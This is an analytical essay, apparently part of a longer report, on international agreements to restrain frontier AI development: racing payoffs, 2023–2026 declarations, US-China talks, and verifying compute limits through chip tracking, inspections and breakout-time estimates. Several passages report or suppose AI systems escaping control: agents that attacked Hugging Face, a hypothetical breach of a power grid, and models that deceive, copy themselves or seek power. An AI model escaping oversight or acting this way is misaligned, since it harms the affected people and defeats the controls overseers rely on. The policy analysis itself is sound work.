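The state needs to be 89% sure of its rival if the risk is 6%, 47% sure if it is 10%, and 20% sure if it is 20%. Evidence that the danger is large can therefore reduce how much trust is needed, provided both governments believe it.

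### If the assumptions are wrong

Governments may disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 0.5% and the other at 10%. The optimist races whatever the other does. If the pessimist sees this, it races too, because its payoff is −5.5 if it races and −10 if it holds back. One government that is confident the risk is low can therefore draw the other into a race that the other thinks is a terrible mistake.

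If one state is stronger and has a 90% chance of winning, it prefers racing to mutual restraint as long as the risk is below about 4.6%, while the weaker state prefers mutual restraint at any level of risk. The stronger state will therefore tend to resist limits its rival proposes and to suspect that the rival only wants time to catch up.

The more a state fears losing to its rival, the more it must trust that rival before holding back. If losing were worth −50 instead of 0, a state facing a 10% risk would have to be 84% sure that its rival would also hold back, instead of 47%.

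The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but competition may make both sides careless, which would make restraint easier. If one racer creates a 10% risk and two create a 20% risk, a state whose rival is racing has an expected payoff of −10 if it stays out and −16 if it joins in. It should then stay out whether or not its rival races. This is the best argument for stopping alone, but it works only if the second racer adds at least roughly five percentage points of risk.

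The example also assumes that each state chooses once, in secret. If a state can see its rival racing early enough to join in, the cheater gets 1.9, the payoff when both race, instead of 6.7 at a 3% risk. That is less than the 4 it gave up by cheating. Reliable checks could therefore make restraint worthwhile even in the range where a promise alone fails.

### Why states agree more easily about other people

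States can agree to guard against hostile use by third parties, such as terrorists, without giving up the prize for winning the race. Suppose that tighter controls on who can use AI models lower each state's payoff by 0.1, and that a terrorist attack would lower each state's payoff by 100. If one state's controls cut the chance of an attack by one percentage point, that state gains 1 on average and loses 0.1, even if its rival does nothing. It doesn't need to trust or inspect its rival, and the controls don't slow its own laboratories.

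By contrast, a state that limits its own projects could trade a value of 10 for a value of 4, and lose even that if its rival cheats. The talks between Washington and Beijing fit this pattern. VOA (2026), citing people who briefed Reuters, reports that some of the talks planned for November 2026 were about managing misuse. The pattern has limits because states also use hackers themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has alleged that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks, but a government is unlikely to agree that its own hackers are the hostile users.

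### What states had agreed by December 2026

| Agreement | Does it bind? | Does it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes, as a shared concern |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | No | Yes, including models that evade oversight |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2025 and 2026 | No | Not specifically |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it | Only indirectly |
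| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2025 | No | The panel can study it, but cannot make rules |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | No | Yes |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Both governments announced it, but it was not operating in mid-November | It could carry warnings |
| US-China understanding on military decisions, 2026 | No written text | Only in military decisions |
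| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | No, it records a common understanding | Not specifically |

The early summits dealt most directly with survival. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In Seoul the following May, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more detailed statement, which China did not join. It named risks such as models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission.

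The emphasis then moved towards growth and access, and the commitments to prevent loss of control became weaker as more states signed. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. All three endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later, but it was voluntary and mainly about sharing AI's benefits.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both restricted to non-military matters. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

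The panel published its first short report on 21 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). It warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face, as Aguirre recounts in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026). A panel like this can narrow the disagreement about *p*, which helps if that disagreement is what keeps states racing. But a government that voted against the panel may not believe its findings.

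The only treaty in the table is the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to take effect. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. The convention exempts national defence, including military projects, and most research on systems not yet in use, so it does not cover the stage at which a developer might first lose control of a model.

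### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. At their Washington summit that September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's new name for AI.

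The channel could be valuable even though it doesn't limit anyone's projects. If agents from an American laboratory escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take this for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Washington could give one only if it knew what had happened, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it to its own agents. The channel would work much better if both countries also required developers to report such escapes within hours.

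The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi on keeping AI "under human control" but does not mention military decisions.

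Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in two seconds is "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. The understanding addresses part of the structural harm described earlier, but the governments have not yet put its terms in writing.

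The agreement was probably easy to reach because neither leader wants to lose command of his own army. Bessent separated it from the race, in which he said "we must stay ahead". A limit on training would have been much harder to agree on.

### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump's remarks resemble the position of a leading state in the example. After the September summit, he said the United States was at least a year ahead and was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). At the Shenzhen summit, he called AI "almost completely good" and said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". He then told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Someone who believes that winning matters that much and that the danger is that small would choose to race.

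But Trump has not been consistent. The day after rejecting global regulation, he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, without saying what they would be or when they would apply. He also told a reporter that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He may object more to UN rules than to a bargain between the two strongest countries. If so, diplomacy has a better chance than the speech suggests, since those two countries could largely limit frontier AI themselves.

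China's position has changed less. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 already called for AI to remain under human control, and it opposed "exclusive groups" and attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. In Washington in September 2026, Xi said that competition should stay "within bounds" and be "a race of catching up with one another" (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*).

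China's statements ask for both safety and access to chips and technology. An American official could reasonably suspect that China raises safety to help it get the technology, because a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader. But a country that is behind would also want a safety agreement if its fears were sincere, so the official can't tell from the statements whether China means what it says. An offer to let inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence of sincerity.

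### A pact among allies

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI.

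The US and nine allies that signed the AI supply chain pact promised to work together to protect critical infrastructure and sensitive technologies. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, notes that they define sensitive technologies by the military, intelligence or economic advantage that "hostile actors" would gain by stealing or acquiring them. These commitments regulate hostile use between states, but they would not stop a signatory's own laboratory from training a dangerous model.

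The declaration's preamble, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to "SI-led growth". One of the declaration's five proposed working groups, on security and resilience, could take up loss of control if its members wanted to. The signatories discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) by the Emirati state news agency, WAM.

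In the racing model, such a pact could help or hurt. If allies pool their projects, fewer teams race, and members that control the chip supply could later enforce a limit on training. But the pact may increase enmity with China, whose foreign ministry responded by objecting again to "exclusive groupings". Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the members ever offer China terms under which both sides would hold back.

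### Countries without a project of their own

Most countries cannot win the race but would share in any catastrophe. In the example, such a country gains nothing from an American or a Chinese victory, so it prefers mutual restraint at any level of risk. But it has no AI project of its own that it could offer to stop in return.

Finland and Norway launched the main statement of this view, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September 2026. It carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders asked companies to accept independent evaluation and compulsory testing before deployment, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI crosses certain capability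 thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)).

The leaders want this oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Many poorer countries fear that rich ones will use safety as a reason to keep the technology to themselves, so winning their support for a treaty may require sharing medicines, tools or computing power with them.

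The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed this call when it launched, and it sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this call and the San Francisco Declaration, which is a sensible hedge for countries that want protection from the race and also a supply of chips if it continues.

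The EU has more leverage than most of these countries because companies want to sell to its 450 million people. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the call. The EU's AI Act, which covers loss of control, already binds foreign developers that put models on the European market, but it exempts military systems and barely regulates companies' internal use of their models.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the call has the wrong target because society is losing control of the companies, not the technology. He adds that a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies would carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. Governments could do this immediately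 and without anyone's consent, which is a strong advantage. It would do much less to restrain a state that wants to race, because a government is unlikely to imprison executives for building what it asked them to build.

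## Verifying and enforcing an international agreement

When each side would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, rival states need checks that catch a cheat early enough to stop it. The earlier example of two states suggests how good those checks must be. At a 3% risk of catastrophe, a state can expect 4 if both hold back and 6.7 if it races alone. Suppose inspectors discover a secret project with probability *c*, and the cheat then gets 0 because other countries shut the project down. Cheating pays only if

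6.7(1 − *c*) > 4, so *c* must be below about 40%.

If sanctions lower a cheating government's payoff after discovery to −5, a 23% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. Imperfect checks can therefore deter a government that weighs the expected payoffs. But a government that cheated anyway would probably not be caught, and one secret project might be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

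MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, contains the most detailed plan for checking compliance. Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

### Two governments, each with a veto

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later and would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, check data centres and decide which research to restrict. Its director could tighten a compute limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

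Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. They would check that the code used only training methods on an approved list. The draft also limits further training of existing models, many of which are already public, to 10²³ FLOP.

Giving control to the two leading AI powers is realistic, because neither would accept limits from a body it could not influence. But it is also a serious flaw, because China or the United States could block any inspection on its own territory and any ruling that it had broken the treaty. A member that suspects a hidden site can request a "challenge inspection". The council must approve the request unanimously, and the host must then open the site within 24 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead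 unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it.

The draft partly compensates for the veto. The United States and China would keep watching each other through satellites and other intelligence methods, and both governments would receive everything the inspectors learned. Vetoing an inspection would therefore look suspicious, even if the treaty allowed it. A better rule for a two-member council would let each member order a fixed number of inspections of the other.

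### Finding chips that nobody declared

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s into declared sites and register the chips. Owners could keep using their chips remotely, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

A state that wanted to cheat would leave some chips off the register. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a large cluster needs power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. For small clusters, inspectors would depend more on paperwork and informants.

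| H100s in cluster | Power for the chips alone | Main ways to find it | When Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Satellites, electricity records, sales records | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | The same | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | Sales records, interviews, inspections | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Interviews, undercover purchases, black-market monitoring | Day 100 |
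| 16 | 11 kilowatts | The same, with less confidence | Year 2 |

Sixteen chips use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The two-year estimate for clusters of that size also shows that the 120-day deadline is unrealistic.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as the limit falls. They consider satellites reliable for finding sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, which is roughly 600 times the draft's limit. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15%. Epoch AI used public information and looked only for large sites, so governments with tax records and spies could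 do much better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

States might also hide data centers under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. It is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

Challenge inspections cannot replace this detective work. The draft allows at most 20 a year in each country. If a secret site were among 1,000 suspicious buildings, 20 random visits would have only a 2% chance of finding it. Inspections are useful mainly for confirming suspicions raised by satellite images or informants.

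### Tracking new chips and checking what chips do

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep working even under lower limits, because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. Thieves could still take chips in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips, which might one day be good enough for dangerous training.

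Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections through a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Inspectors must also check what registered chips are doing, because a data centre used to answer customers' questions could also be used to train a new model in secret. Inspectors could install slow cables between the chips, which would hinder training more than ordinary use. This difference may shrink, because much of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes to having the model produce answers, which looks like ordinary use.

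*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a way to audit a data centre's work. The operator declares each job, and physically secure chips rerun a sample to check whether the results match. Power meters and other sensors then show how much computing was done overall. Suppose the meters suggest that 10,000 H100s were busy, but the declared jobs account for only 8,000. The other 2,000 could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, so the operator would have to explain the difference. A careful operator could still hide a smaller discrepancy within the meters' margin of error.

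If no check gives enough confidence, the last resort is again to switch the chips off.

### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on chips would not stop researchers from finding algorithms that need fewer chips. Steady progress would give governments some warning, but a single discovery can bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A completely different approach to AI might need very few chips.

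The draft agreement would restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, ways to split training among small sites, and improved AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work.

Chip inspections would miss much of this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations were developed with fewer than eight H100s, and the draft treaty leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored. Researchers would still need more chips to test which ideas work at scale.

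Scher lists 28 ways to enforce or verify a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, undercover operations and auditors inside AI companies. He informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. The compute needed falls threefold each year. If that fall slowed in proportion to the cut in research, a hundredfold safety margin would last 42 years at the 10% level instead of 4.2. This is speculative, because a few determined researchers might make most of the discoveries. AI systems may also take over the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than human experts.

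Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each person in a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that nobody reports it that year is 0.7% for a team of 500 and 82% for a team of 20. Research by a small group on ordinary computers is therefore the hardest violation to catch.

### What inspectors could do today

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even if governments need them very soon, provided the monitored countries cooperate to some extent. But it finds that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of development.

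| Task | Possible now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centres | Satellites, electricity and sales records | Better ways to detect deliberate concealment |
| Finding small clusters | Sales records and informants, unreliably | A method that could find nearly all of them |
| Tracking new chips | Inspectors at factories and along delivery routes | Tamper-resistant location checks |
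| Checking what chips do | Inspectors at the site, or switching chips off | Proof of what a chip computed that does not reveal secrets |
| Checking research | Interviews, audits and rewards for whistleblowers | Automated code review that a developer or an AI cannot fool |

Scher and colleagues think tamper-resistant controls that could withstand a capable state are two to five years away, with weaker versions possible in months. Governments could already verify a limit on the largest training runs using people, satellites and power switches, but nobody can yet verify worldwide compliance with a limit of sixteen chips. A treaty could start with large sites and extend to smaller ones as the methods improve, although this would give states more time to hide chips.

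### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would need to build what an agreement forbids after leaving or breaking it. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran needed two or three months to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The deal was meant to lengthen this to at least a year, so that other governments would have a chance to notice and respond.

The breakout time for AI could be much shorter, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, a run of 10²⁶ would take

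10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days.

With a million chips, the training run would take 28 hours. Preparing the data and testing the model would add time, and nobody knows how large a run would produce superintelligence.

The draft gives an accused country five days to explain itself and, if the council then orders an inspection, another 24 hours to open the site. Even if the council decided instantly, six of the 12 days could pass before inspectors arrived. Inspectors already at the data centre could raise the alarm much sooner, but that would not stop the run.

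Destroying every AI chip and chip factory might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but it would also end useful services. Scher and colleagues mention several compromises, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or moving important data centres to other countries. They leave the mutual switches out of the main text, but based on the arithmetic, a treaty that keeps millions of chips in use would probably need something like them. The switches would also be dangerous, since an enemy or a hacker could use them to shut down services that hospitals rely on.

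### Sanctions, force and the risk of war

A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. A government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and years of sanctions have not made it disarm.

Under the draft, members would normally start with trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never joined. A state could act without the council's permission, though the council would review the action afterwards. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and it could not annex territory.

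Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but they might break that promise after an actual attack, particularly if the two sides disagreed about the evidence. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack can also lead a country to continue a project in secret. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme whose extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

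Threats of military enforcement are credible mainly against weaker countries. If the United States or China broke the treaty, an attack by the other could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. Their compliance would depend on both continuing to think that an AI race is worse than restraint.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think mutual threats could restrain great powers even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear threat of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its project, starting with covert interference and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. No state would attempt to dominate, because it would expect to be sabotaged. They say they are describing how states may soon behave, not recommending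 attacks, though they also suggest ways to keep the standoff stable.

MAIM needs less trust than a treaty, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that it works only if governments already believe their rivals would strike. A leader who doubted this might continue an AI project until a strike came. Better algorithms and chips are also likely to make projects easier to hide, so the deterrent may be temporary. Another objection is that states would want AI systems that favoured their own side and policed its rivals, and training them this way could make the systems more likely to seek power. The paper acknowledges that an open race also increases the risk of escalation.

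Barnett and Scher identify a conflict between MAIM and good security. Each project would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and thieves, but insecure enough for rival states to watch and sabotage it. They rate the risk of war under MAIM as high and the risk of loss of control as medium, and they rate both risks as low under a coordinated halt. They favour a halt, so they may have rated it more favourably, but the security conflict is a serious problem whichever policy one prefers.

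### A joint project or an inspection agency

A joint project would try to remove states' incentive to race. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence. Scientists from all member countries would work there under tight security, and nobody else could train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Officials would also build a "kill switch" for emergencies and hold regular drills to measure how quickly they could stop a training run or withdraw a model. Other designs could also use such drills.

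MAGIC would still require verification, because inspectors would have to ensure that nobody trained a larger model elsewhere. Scher and colleagues also object that an international laboratory would know no better than a private one how to align advanced AI. They would consider a joint project only after alignment research had a years-long record of success.

Secrets can also leak from a shared laboratory. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium-enrichment company. The centrifuge designs he took home helped Pakistan build its bomb. Someone who memorized a few important algorithms at MAGIC might do as much damage without taking any documents.

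Norway's prime minister suggested an inspection agency like the IAEA, which would leave AI development to countries and companies but check that they obeyed agreed limits. Other countries might accept permanent, neutral inspectors more readily than a council run by the United States and China. But the IAEA cannot punish violations, only report them to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto action.

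### What earlier agreements could measure

| Agreement | What inspectors could measure | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Uranium mines and large processing plants | Private companies already own millions of chips |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty, 1968 | The amount of uranium and plutonium at declared sites | A count of chips does not show what they compute |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Very little, and it had no inspectors | Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories |
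| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production, trade and gases in the air | Training leaves no chemical trace |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared stocks, factories and chemical samples | Owners can copy a model before inspectors delete it |

The Baruch Plan resembled a joint project. The United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the world's dangerous atomic activities, and punish violators without any country having a veto. America would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and would not surrender its veto, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Any AI agreement would face the same dispute over who must give something up first, especially if one country was ahead. MIRI's draft avoids the dispute over vetoes by giving both powers a veto, which makes the treaty easier to sign but harder to enforce.

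The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today, including the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. The International Atomic Energy Agency helped by using cameras, seals and measurements to account for nuclear material. Iraq still hid much of its weapons work while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, which led the agency to seek wider access from 1997. The treaty requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that copied this rule would exempt the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place. Four additional nuclear-armed countries is a fair result for a nuclear treaty, but an AI treaty would have failed if four additional countries built superintelligence.

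The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, after helping to launch it, secretly built the world's largest germ-weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but its first senior defector did not reach the West until 1989. This is strong evidence against relying on whistleblowers in a police state, where far fewer than 1% of workers in any year may dare to speak out or even know what their project is for.

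In 2023, inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, some 72,000 tonnes. But Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013. No member has ever demanded a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of cheating, perhaps because an accusation is politically damaging, and embarrassing if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty would therefore do well to make some surprise inspections routine, for example by choosing sites by lottery, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

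The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most successful of the five. Its members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. It paid poorer members to change their factories and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. MIRI's draft copies the trade restriction by letting only members buy AI chips. When someone began making a banned gas again, scientists detected it in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI produces no equivalent evidence that distant sensors could detect. Industry could also sell substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, but a company that gives up more capable AI has nothing equally profitable to sell.

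### Leaked secrets and concentrated power

Inspectors who can recognise forbidden training methods could also steal lawful ones. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose commercial and defence secrets. American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s. MIRI's draft treaty would keep code and data at the site, record who looked at them and rely more on automatic checks in military facilities. These measures would reduce theft, but an inspector could still remember an idea and leak it, which could also help someone build a system that the treaty forbids.

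The draft would also concentrate power, since the council could amend the treaty without asking the treaty's other members. India has always refused to join the non-proliferation treaty because it allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons, and countries outside the AI council could object to similarly unequal treatment. Adding members would make the council fairer, but each new member would have a veto because the council decides by consensus.

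### The price in surveillance

At first, the draft would affect few people's computers, because individuals rarely own more than sixteen H100s. The research ban is more intrusive. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier. They might face the regular interviews that Barnett suggests, monitoring software on their devices, and checks on their employment. Scher also considers lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

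Even with a fairly accurate test, most of the people flagged would be innocent. Suppose officials screen 30,000 researchers, of whom 10 are breaking the rules. A test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 9 violators and about 1,500 innocent researchers. Officials could use the results to decide whom to question further, but punishing anyone on that basis would be unjust.

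Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is the greater threat to freedom, because the first controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unmatched power. This is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who doubt that it is coming have no reason to accept surveillance now as protection against a tyranny that may never be possible.

The surveillance could also grow. If algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, people could eventually develop dangerous AI on home computers, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those morally undesirable. A treaty could forbid such monitoring in advance and require a judge's warrant for searches, as Scher suggests. In democracies, courts and journalists could help enforce these limits. An authoritarian government could ignore them and use the ban on dangerous research as an excuse to imprison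 its critics, and the other members might tolerate this to keep that government in the treaty.
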